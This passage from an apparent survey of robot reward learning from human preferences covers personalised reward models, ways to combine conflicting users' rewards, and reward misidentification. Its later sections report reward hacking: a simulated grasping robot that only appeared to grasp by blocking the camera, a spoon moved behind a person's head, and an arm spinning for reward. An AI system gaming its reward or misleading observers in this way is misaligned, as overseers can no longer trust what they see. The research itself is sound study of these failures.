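Information gain learned the reward better with few features, and CMA-ES-IG learned it better with many. CMA-ES-IG also showed users better trajectories for every number of features tested. With 32 features, it generated a query in 5 milliseconds, while information gain took over 6 seconds.

In four simulated design and control tasks with four features each, information gain again had the highest alignment. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03, but their averages for designing a robot's voice differ by 0.05 (0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain).

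They then asked 14 people aged 19 to 32 to teach two real robots. A robot arm handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. Participants ranked three trajectories at a time and tried all three methods on each robot.

| Average rating | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot adapts to the user (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
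| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall preference (0 to 2) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People significantly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall and thought it adapted to them more than either alternative. They found it significantly easier than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. This supports the view that people object to information gain's apparent lack of progress more than to the difficulty of informative queries. Participants ranked information gain last even though its progress was not completely hidden, since they could press a button at any time to see the trajectory the robot expected them to like best.

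The study was small, and it measured people's impressions rather than whether the robot had learned their preferences correctly. Both robots used only four to six features, the range where information gain had been more accurate in simulation. So a user might enjoy teaching with CMA-ES-IG more but end up with a slightly less accurate reward.

CMA-ES-IG also assumes a single user with stable preferences. If the two banana users took turns, they would pull the centre of the search back and forth between the top and bottom shelves.

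## Using several reward functions on one robot

A robot that has learned the reward functions of both banana users still has to choose one shelf. The choice is easy if the robot knows which user it is working for, and with a mixture model it can often identify the user from a few of their answers. But a mixture model describes everyone with the same small set of reward functions, so someone who mildly prefers the top shelf and strongly dislikes fast movement may not match any of them.

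### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed set of modes with a hidden vector $z$, a short list of numbers that describes one user. The method, VPL, trains a single neural network to give a reward $r(s, z)$ to any state $s$ for any user. In the banana task, one number might be enough. If the network learns to give the top shelf $2z$ points and the bottom shelf $-2z$, a user with $z = 1$ chooses the top shelf 98% of the time, one with $z = 0.1$ chooses it 60% of the time, and one with $z = -1$ nearly always chooses the bottom.

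Nobody observes $z$, so a second network, the encoder, estimates it. The encoder takes a few comparisons $D$ by the same person, between 2 and 16 in the robot experiments, and returns a normal distribution $q(z \mid D)$, which is narrow if the answers were informative. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\left[\log P(y \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\right),$$

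averaged over users. The first term is high when the reward network, given $z$, predicts the person's answers $y$ well under the Bradley–Terry model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a prior $p(z)$ that all users share. This penalty discourages the encoder from giving each user an arbitrary code that would be useless for anyone new. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the answers, which would otherwise require an integral over every possible $z$.

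The policy also takes $z$ as an input. During training, the algorithm draws vectors from the prior, uses them to label recorded runs with rewards, and trains the policy on those runs. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their vector and the policy adapts without retraining. The only extra data the method needs, compared with ordinary preference learning, is a record of which answers came from the same person.

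Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated tasks. In a maze, users wanted the robot to go to different places. A robot arm had to put a box in one of two spots on a table. A mobile robot had to leave a bowl in one of five places in a home, such as the desk or the sofa. Another had to tidy a kitchen for users who sorted objects either by material or by function. On all four tasks, policies trained with VPL succeeded more often than policies trained with one shared reward or with distributional preference learning.

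The shared reward failed in the ways expected from averaging. In the maze, it blended two goals and the policy went to the wrong place, while VPL did about as well as a policy given the true goal. In the bowl task, the shared reward favored the desk because most users did. VPL also performed better in a version with 100 users.

All of these users were programs whose preferences the researchers had chosen. The two household tasks involved only one decision, where to put the object, and built-in routines did the rest. The experiments therefore show that VPL can separate users with clearly different goals. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that large, realistic datasets from people who disagree did not exist when they wrote.

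Choosing the questions by information gain about $z$ reduced the number needed for identification. According to the main text, half as many questions gave the same performance; according to the appendix, about two were needed instead of eight. In the kitchen, accuracy rose with the number of questions, because many of them concerned objects that everyone would put in the same place.

A hidden vector seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. In a language-model experiment with one simulated user, VPL predicted 77.2% of preferences correctly and an ordinary reward model 77.0%. With two users and a small language model, VPL scored 74.8% and the ordinary reward model 49.8%, but the researchers had removed every pair on which the users agreed, so no reward function shared by both users could have scored much above 50%.

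### Adapting a reward in a few steps

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, do without a hidden vector and instead adjust the reward network itself. They use meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which the network can learn a new task quickly. If $\psi$ stands for the network's parameters, $D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$ and $L$ for the Bradley–Terry loss, pretraining minimises

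$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \eta \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The loss inside the sum is the loss after a step of training on task $i$, so the result may be mediocre on every earlier task but improves fast on any of them. For a new task, the algorithm starts from $\psi$ and takes a few more steps on the new answers. Each time more answers arrive, it goes back to $\psi$ and repeats the adaptation with all of them.

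They pretrained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested on six others, with a program doing the ranking. The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all of the test tasks with a twentieth of the queries used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch. That can still be over a thousand queries, since PEBBLE needed about 25,000 to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250.

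Real people then taught the system four simulated tasks. They often couldn't tell the two clips apart because the algorithm selected pairs on which its reward estimates disagreed, so the researchers let them skip questions. PEBBLE failed completely to learn to close a window from people's answers, but it made progress on closing a door, which the robot can do by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward gave higher scores to taking hold of the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh suggest that pretraining held their method back on this task.

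They also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm, using artificial comparisons for pretraining. For two reaching goals, the arm ended an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres from the target, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 centimetres using PEBBLE. For pushing a block, the errors were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 using PEBBLE.

These experiments involved new tasks, not users who disagreed about the same task. The mathematics would allow earlier users to replace earlier tasks, but as with the door, a reward pretrained on people who all like gentle movement may take many answers to adapt to someone who doesn't. VPL has a similar weakness because its encoder has learned to describe only the kinds of users in its training data.

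### Asking about one criterion at a time

Some conflicts arise because "which is better?" combines several questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that moves toast to a plate. In one run it picks the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which run was better overall but easy to say which was more hygienic.

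Annotators compare two videos on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, learns a reward $r(\xi \mid c)$ for trajectory $\xi$ on criterion $c$. Its loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss summed over the criteria. Because the criteria are given as phrases, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

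The policy then trains on all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into its instructions. A user requests a combination of scores, such as high hygiene and moderate speed. The researchers standardise the scores for each criterion to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a requested score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average run's.

They tested the method on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method and task. The table compares the method with a policy trained on overall preferences and with one that imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs.

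| Success rate | Separate criteria | Overall preference | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method because the other policies had no way to receive the request and chose among three bowls roughly at random. Without that task, the new method still leads by a wide margin, averaging 73% against 39% and 40%. The amount of data doesn't explain this lead either. For the toast task, the new method's annotators compared 295 pairs on about five criteria each, while the overall-preference policy's annotators gave one answer for each of 1,492 pairs and so watched five times as many videos.

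The separate scores also let the robot combine behaviours. In a simulated task, some demonstrations put a nut on the left peg quickly, but those that put it on the right peg were all slow. The policy learned to put the nut on the right peg quickly, taking 35% less time than a policy trained on the same number of overall preferences.

The annotators were real people, but they chose their own criteria only for the toast, where they used 41 different phrases. Torne and colleagues didn't study disagreement between annotators, but their method should still remove some conflicts. The two banana users can agree on which run was faster, which was cleaner and which ended at the top shelf, and disagree only about which scores to request. The method won't help if people apply a criterion differently. If half of them think toast looks best in the middle of the plate and half prefer it near the edge,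 the learned "quality of plating" is again an average of the two preferences.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated four-legged robot, using a language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of people to compare runs. The model compares how well the robot keeps to the commanded velocity, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. With a separate prompt for each objective and a majority vote over repeated answers, its answers matched an expert's reward function on 88% of pairs for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When it gave one overall judgement, the match was 63%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the overall judgement had to match the expert's full reward function, but they fit the toast example.

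MAPL adds the three scores using weights the researchers set by hand: 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability, and 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain. Policies trained on the sum matched or beat policies trained on the expert's reward on all four terrains. Changing the weights on velocity and stability made little difference as long as they stayed large, while a large weight on smoothness led to poor walking. A robot dog's objectives are fairly easy to combine because stability also helps it keep to its speed, whereas the two banana users prefer different shelves, so they can't both be satisfied.

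### Three shelves, three answers

Suppose the robot has learned two reward functions, one for users who prefer the top shelf and one for users who prefer the bottom shelf. The first group gave 60% of the rankings and the second gave 40%. When the robot uses the middle shelf, it knocks something off one time in five. Both groups score a run there at 7 points if nothing falls and −8 if something does, so the average is 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 8 = 4 points.

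| | Top-shelf users (60%) | Bottom-shelf users (40%) | Weighted average | Worse-off group | Average of the worst 20% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top shelf | 10 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom shelf | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Middle shelf | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | −8 |

A robot that maximises the weighted average chooses the top shelf, one that protects the worse-off group chooses the middle shelf, and one that tries to avoid the worst outcomes chooses the bottom shelf. So even a robot with everyone's exact reward function may have no obvious best action.

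### Identify the user, or ask

If the robot knows who wants the banana put away, it can choose that person's favourite shelf. In the example, this earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points on average, far more than always using any one shelf would earn. Poddar and colleagues defend this approach, saying they want to adapt to each user instead of reconciling users with each other.

They also warn that a system that adapts to everyone may flatter people or help those with bad intentions, and suggest that designers could list topics on which it shouldn't adapt. For example, a household robot might learn each person's favourite shelf but keep knives the same distance from everyone. Identifying the user also doesn't help when both users are in the kitchen and care where the banana goes.

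A robot that isn't sure which shelf the user prefers can ask. Suppose it gets the right answer 90% of the time. Following the answer earns 8.46 points on average, compared with 6 for going straight to the top shelf, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption lowers the score by less than 2.46 points. The user could also state a preference along with the task. The benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tests whether robots can follow such instructions, using 37 preferences such as which way a mug's handle should face.

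Asking also works when two users are present, because they can settle the conflict themselves. They might agree on something the robot hasn't considered, such as a bowl on the table. But someone has to be there to answer, and a robot that asks about every object doesn't save much work.

### Maximise the average

If the robot can't identify the user or ask, and only one person will be affected, the weighted average is the natural choice. The 60% is then the probability that this person is a top-shelf user, and the average is their expected reward. If the banana matters to the whole household, 60% is the share of its members who are top-shelf users, and using the average means weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

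In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for making that trade. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses between gambles as expected utility theory requires. If the group is also indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Each reward function can be weighted by its share in the learned mixture, but the shares reflect the people who answered the queries, who may differ from the people who live with the robot. Small errors in the shares can also change the decision. In the example, the robot chooses the top shelf only if top-shelf users make up more than 53% of the total, and fifteen rankings can't distinguish 53% from 60%. A small group may also lose influence both because its share is low and because the prior shrinks its estimated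 rewards.

Torne and colleagues object to weighted sums for a different reason. They argue that combining all the criteria into one number makes a robot more likely to exploit errors in the reward. In a simulated task of sorting two objects into boxes, a policy trained on the average of the criteria succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for their method. The training procedures also differed, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

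### Protect the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues defend the maximin rule, which they take from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. If $J_m(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under mode $m$, the robot should choose the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_m J_m(\pi).$$

The philosopher John Rawls argued for a similar priority in 1971, but he applied it to society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, not to how satisfied people are.

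Part of the case for maximin is what happens to minorities otherwise. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a language model to write film reviews on preferences from a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. With one shared reward, the reviews were very positive and ignored the request for brevity. They also prove that the shared reward's parameters differ from those of group $m$ by at least

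$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \alpha_m)}{4D},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and $D$ limits the size of the features. The bound is larger for smaller and more unusual groups. This is a good argument against learning one reward from everyone's answers. It doesn't show that maximin is better than a weighted average of separately learned rewards.

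Maximin ignores how many people are in each group. If top-shelf users made up 99% of the household's visitors, the rule would still choose the middle shelf, lowering the reward by 6 points for them to raise it by 4 for the remaining 1%. Modes that aren't real groups can also distort the choice. Suppose the second mode comes from someone who clicked at random, and its fitted reward is 0 for every shelf. The lowest reward is then 0 whichever shelf the robot chooses, so maximin scores all three equally. The weighted average would still favour the top shelf, because the random clicks add nothing to any option.

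If the robot puts away a banana every day, it can do better than always using the middle shelf. Using the top shelf one day in three and the bottom shelf on the others gives both groups 5.33 points on average. This policy also maximises a weighted average, but with weights of 53% and 47%, the pair that makes the best achievable average as low as possible. This holds more generally, and *MPO* (2025), a paper on language models, describes maximin as a generalisation of the weighted sum in which the weights are chosen this way.

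### Limit the risk

A robot can also judge each shelf by its bad outcomes. The last column of the table averages the worst 20% of cases, whether because fruit fell or because the robot misjudged the user. The 5th-percentile bound in Bayesian REX and the bottom-1% score in distributional preference learning are similar.

The main difficulty is deciding what share of the worst outcomes to average. In the example, the robot chooses the bottom shelf if it averages the worst 57% of outcomes or less, and the top shelf if it averages more. Averaging all the outcomes gives the ordinary weighted average. A very cautious rule may also lead the robot to do nothing, if doing nothing has no bad outcomes.

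Limiting only the risks that everyone dislikes often makes more sense. The household could rule out any shelf with more than a 10% chance of a spill, which would exclude the middle one. The two groups disagree about the top and bottom shelves, so the robot would choose between those by asking, or by using the average if nobody is there.

### Points have no common scale

The table assumes that a point means the same to both groups. But rankings don't determine the scale of each mode's rewards or the constant added to them. Myers and colleagues' prior on the weights picks one version of each reward function, and there is no reason to think those versions make the groups comparable.

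Adding 5 points to all the bottom-shelf users' rewards changes none of their predicted rankings. Their rewards become 5 for the top shelf, 9 for the middle and 13 for the bottom, and maximin now chooses the top shelf instead of the middle one. The weighted average still chooses the same shelf as before, because every shelf's average rises by 2 points.

A change of scale does affect the average. If the bottom-shelf users answered twice as carefully, their fitted rewards would double to 0, 16 and 8. The bottom shelf's weighted average reward would rise to 8.2, above the top shelf's 6, although nobody's preferences had changed.

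One way to handle the unknown constants is to measure how many points each group loses compared with its favourite shelf. Bottom-shelf users lose 8 points with the top shelf, top-shelf users lose 7 with the bottom shelf, and nobody loses more than 6 with the middle shelf. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects the middle shelf, whatever constant is added to any group's rewards. But with the doubled rewards it selects the bottom shelf, so the choice still depends on the scale of each group's rewards.

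Another remedy is to rescale each group's rewards so that its best option is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. With the original three shelves, averaging still selects the top shelf and maximin still selects the middle one. Suppose the dataset also includes a run that leaves the banana on the floor, which top-shelf users value at −30 and bottom-shelf users at −2. Rescaling then puts top-shelf users' rewards for the three shelves between 0.825 and 1, so they seem almost indifferent between them. Adding this run makes both rules choose the bottom shelf, even though nobody wants the banana on the floor.

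When Poddar and colleagues trained one policy for many users, the rewards for different vectors $z$ had very different sizes, which made training harder. They replaced each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in a sample, which amounts to a separate Borda count for each user. This put all rewards between 0 and 1, and in the maze the policy succeeded more often than with unscaled rewards.

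The rescaling was meant to make training work, and it does that well. But when used to compare people, it can't separate careful answers from strong preferences, since consistent answers spread the rewards across the range and careless ones keep them close to 0.5.

The robot does not need a common scale for different people's reward functions if it identifies the user or asks, because it then maximises only one person's function. Adding a constant to that function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which shelf is best. A limit on the chance of a spill does not need a common scale either, because it is a probability.

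## Why a reward that ranks accurately can still mislead a robot

A reward function can correctly predict nearly all of the rankings it wasn't trained on and still produce bad behaviour when a robot maximises it. Tien and colleagues call this failure reward misidentification. It can happen even when the robot has only one user and so faces no conflicts between users' preferences.

### How it differs from other failures

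A misidentified reward still ranks held-out comparisons accurately, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem. This differs from overfitting, in which the reward model memorises its training comparisons and does badly on new ones.

Reinforcement learning can also fail with a good reward, because the learner doesn't find the behaviour that scores highest. Longer training or a better algorithm should then help. If the reward is misidentified, the same changes may only make the robot better at the wrong behaviour.

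Goal misgeneralisation can produce behaviour that looks like the result of reward misidentification, but the training reward is correct. In reward misidentification the reward is wrong, so even a perfect learner would behave badly. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, illustrate goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. The agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, but it may learn to run to the right instead, and it will then miss a coin placed elsewhere.

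When a reward ranks accurately but still misleads a robot, the usual cause is a feature that accompanies success in the ranked runs without being what people want. The reward model can use this feature to predict rankings. Held-out runs from the same source don't reveal the mistake, because the feature accompanies success there too. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and it often finds states where the feature has an extreme value and is no longer related to success. The ranked data contain few such states, so they do little to correct the reward.

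### Three simulated tasks

Tien and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot uses a spoon to bring pieces of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

A program supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. For each task, they trained an expert policy on that reward and recorded it at six levels of random actions, from none to all, much as D-REX does. The largest dataset had 324 runs, and the program compared every pair, producing 52,326 preferences. A neural network learned a reward from these preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three training attempts.

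| Task | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The test pairs came from 60 separate runs. Accuracy on them was close to accuracy on the training pairs, which rules out serious overfitting. The resulting policies still had low success rates.

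To rule out a failure of reinforcement learning, the researchers scored both policies with the learned reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward got 277 points, while the policy that fed the person 99% of the time got 124. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher in the other two tasks, so reinforcement learning had succeeded at maximising the reward it received.

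This last check can also show that the problem isn't the reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the policy trained on the largest dataset earned 1,237 true points, compared with 3,447 for the expert. Under the learned reward, the expert scored 816 and the trained policy 191, so the reward ranked them correctly and the problem was in the training. Tien and colleagues attribute the good reward to the simplicity of the task, since success depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the network.

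More data produced a large improvement only in Feeding, where increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. The same increase raised the success rate from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

The high test accuracies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many test pairs probably compare a nearly perfect run with a largely random one, and even a crude reward can rank those correctly. A test of closely matched runs would be harder, but it would still miss behaviour that appears in none of those runs.

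### The spoon behind the head

The learned reward for feeding kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, so the robot moved it behind the person's head. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along a line from the front of the face to the back, with $d = 0$ at the mouth and negative values in front of it. The part of the true reward that depends on distance to the mouth is highest at $d = 0$ and falls on both sides, like $-|d|$. The network learned something closer to $d$ itself.

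| Position of the spoon | Score from $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Score from $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | 20 |

The two scores are identical in front of the face, and most of the recorded runs approached from there. If only 2.4% of the test pairs had depended on what happens behind the mouth, the network could have misranked them all and still reached its 97.6% accuracy.

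In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. High joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave them a small positive weight. A small weight can have a large effect if the feature has a wide range. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.1 points and speeds in the ranked runs differ by at most 2 units. Speed then changes a score by at most 0.2 points, which rarely alters a ranking, but a robot spinning at 100 units gains 10 points. The learned reward correctly ranked a run with a folded, still arm below a successful reach, and failed only when the arm began to spin.

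The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The network had given weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints and, as in Feeding, had learned a signed distance.

Tien and colleagues found these errors by calculating how the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. The effect of moving the spoon further back should have reversed at the mouth. A developer can make the same calculation on recorded runs, but needs to know how a correct reward would change. That is easy to work out for a distance but much harder for thirteen interacting features.

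### What makes misidentification more likely

Irrelevant inputs give the network more ways to learn the wrong reward. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs, including joint speeds and the target's coordinates, are not part of the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

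Larger networks did not reliably fix the problem. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the researchers measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer on the ranked data, where ranking accuracy was tested (0.210 compared with 0.233), but further away on the states that the robot visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 compared with 0.598).

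Noisy preferences had a similar effect. The researchers simulated rankers who erred as in the Bradley–Terry model, gave less weight to earlier moments in a run, skipped pairs of poor runs, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse, but test accuracy stayed high and, for two of the four kinds of noise, was at least as high as with a flawless ranker. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on fewer preferences. A few errors were enough to make policies worse, as the Bradley–Terry ranker mislabelled under 3% of pairs.

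Hiding relevant information from the reward model did the most visible harm. In one version of Feeding, the model had information about the spoon but not the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy that also lacked information about the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn the task. When the model had information about the food, the learned reward produced 97% success in this test, far above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that the outcome is sensitive to details of training.

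A network may fail to learn a goal that combines many inputs, even if it has all of them. The simulator counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all of these measurements but still didn't learn what a scratch was. Adding one input that was 1 after a successful scratch and 0 otherwise sharply improved performance.

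Programs did the ranking in all three tasks, and the researchers picked tasks where they had already seen the failure. The experiments show that a reward that ranks accurately can still lead to terrible behaviour, but not how often this happens on a real robot.

### How optimisation turns a small error into a large one

Optimizing an imperfect reward usually helps at first. Suppose $x$ is the share of the food that reaches the person's mouth and $z$ is the speed of the arm, both between 0 and 1. The person's true reward is $x - 0.5z$, since fast movements are frightening, but the robot has learned $x + 0.5z$. Starting with both at zero, the quickest way to raise the learned reward is to increase both, with $x$ growing twice as fast as $z$. By the time all the food arrives, the speed is 0.5 and the true reward has risen to 0.75. After that, the robot can raise the learned reward only by moving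 faster, which lowers the true reward to 0.5 at full speed.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the drop in the same geometric way. While the policy can move in any direction, raising a roughly correct learned reward also raises the true one. Once the policy reaches the limit of what is possible, it has to move along that limit, and the direction that still raises the learned reward may lower the true one.

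Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward rises and then falls during optimisation. They used small simulated problems such as grids and trees, with rewards that mixed the true reward with a random one, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of the experiments. These rewards did not come from rankings, so the figure does not estimate how often the problem affects robots taught by people. The researchers also derive a rule for stopping the optimisation early that provably avoids the drop. Without such a rule, a developer may not notice when the true reward starts to fall, because the learned reward keeps rising.

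### Low error does not guarantee low regret

A policy's regret, its shortfall in true reward, does not always shrink as the reward model's error shrinks. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this even for a very favourable case, where the reward is linear in known features and rankers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

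They first show that fitting by maximum likelihood works on the compared data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the estimated weights $\hat\omega$ satisfy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[(\hat\omega - \omega^\star)^\top \Delta\Phi_t\right]^2 \le C^2\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\omega^\star$ are the true weights, $\Delta\Phi_t$ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison $t$, and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the pairs that people compared. It goes to zero as $n$ grows. It says nothing about a reward gap that no comparison tested, and very little about one that a single comparison tested.

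A robot that picks the option with the highest estimated reward can do badly. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons, there are problems where this robot's expected regret is at least 0.1.

In an invented example, people compare a gentle run and a quick run a million times, and the quick run is better. A third run, in which the robot throws the banana, appears in just one comparison, against the quick run. Its true reward is 2 points lower than the quick run's, so it has a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward of the three because it has never lost a comparison, and the robot throws the banana. The expected loss is 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 points. Another million comparisons of the gentle and quick runs wouldn't change this loss, but they would make the reward model look even more accurate.

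The remedy in their theory is pessimism, which means the robot scores each option by a cautious estimate that is lower for options with little data, as in the lower bound of Bayesian REX. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, and they extend this guarantee to full rankings under Plackett–Luce. But the guarantee requires the comparisons to cover good behaviour well enough, and the original rankings didn't cover the best Breakout policy well enough.

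*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a theoretical paper on training models against an imperfect judge, bounds regret using the error on the queried data and a coverage factor, which becomes large if the optimised model often produces behaviour that the queries rarely covered. A held-out test measures the error but not the coverage factor.

Even perfect coverage isn't always enough. Knox and colleagues showed that if a ranker never makes mistakes, we can't tell from the rankings whether a gamble is worth taking.

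### A grasp that only fooled the camera

In the cases so far, the rankings reflected the true reward apart from some noise, but a ranker can also be systematically wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes people judging video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

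People watching the clips could not tell a real grasp from something that only looked like one, so the reward model learned to reward the appearance of a grasp. It may have predicted their answers perfectly. Asking them about the new behaviour would not have helped, because they would have approved of it again. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. A second camera would presumably have worked too.

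The Fetch study has the same weakness because its users also watched recordings. If a banana looks secure on the screen but is about to roll off the shelf, every user may rank the run highly, and testing the reward on held-out rankings of the same clips won't reveal the error.

### When the model leaves out a mode

A robot that learns only one reward function may be more likely to misidentify the reward in a household where preferences differ. This is an inference from the experiments on noise and hidden causes. Neither Tien and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues tested it.

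A model with one reward can't distinguish a small group's different preferences from mistakes. If a group supplied 3% of the rankings, it could disagree with everyone else about as often as the simulated ranker made the errors that did so much harm, and test accuracy could still be near 97%. The comparison isn't exact, because random errors mostly involve pairs of nearly equal runs, whereas a group's disagreements concern whatever it cares about. A larger group would lower the accuracy noticeably, which would at least give some warning.

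The mode is also a cause of the rankings that is unobserved by the reward model. When Tien and colleagues hid the food, the network gave weight to a joint angle and two commands unrelated to the goal. Something similar could happen in the banana task if the top-shelf user ranks runs filmed in the morning and the bottom-shelf user ranks runs filmed in the evening. The network might learn to score the top shelf higher in daylight and the bottom shelf higher in lamplight. It would then predict new rankings well as long as the users kept to those times, but its predictions would fail if they swapped.

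Opposing preferences can also make a spurious feature relatively more important. In the earlier example, the two groups had weights of +2 and −2 on speed, and the single fitted weight was 0.31. An accidental weight of 0.1 on another feature is a twentieth the size of either group's weight on speed, but about a third of the fitted weight.

Learning a separate reward for each mode should reduce all three effects, though any of these rewards can still be misidentified.

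### Ranking the runs that separate two explanations

The most direct remedy is to include runs in which the misleading feature does not coincide with the goal. For the feeding robot, these would be runs in which the spoon goes past the mouth. Collecting more runs of the same kind does little, as the results for Reacher show.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an algorithm can pick out the useful runs from a fixed dataset. They built six grid tasks, each with a false clue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stands still. Good runs end at the goal, so the water is usually calm there, and a reward model may learn to reward calm water. The agent can then get reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the clue was a position or a colour that matched the goal in 90% of the training layouts but not in the test.

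IMPEC keeps an ordered list of runs. It chooses the next run by information gain, requests a few comparisons to place it in the list, and then derives a preference between that run and every other. The table gives the average true reward over five attempts, for an equal number of comparisons.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | Information gain on pairs | IMPEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty grid | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
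| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal in new places | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC did clearly better on four tasks and about the same on two. Most of the difference came from how often an attempt learned the false clue and failed completely. Five attempts per task is few for such all-or-nothing results, and the researchers say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. They also warn that the method may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong part of the list and produce many wrong preferences.

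Choosing pairs by information gain was no better than ordinary preference learning in most of the tasks, so active querying alone doesn't prevent misidentification. A method that works on a fixed dataset can only find counterexamples the dataset already contains.

### Asking about the robot's new behaviour

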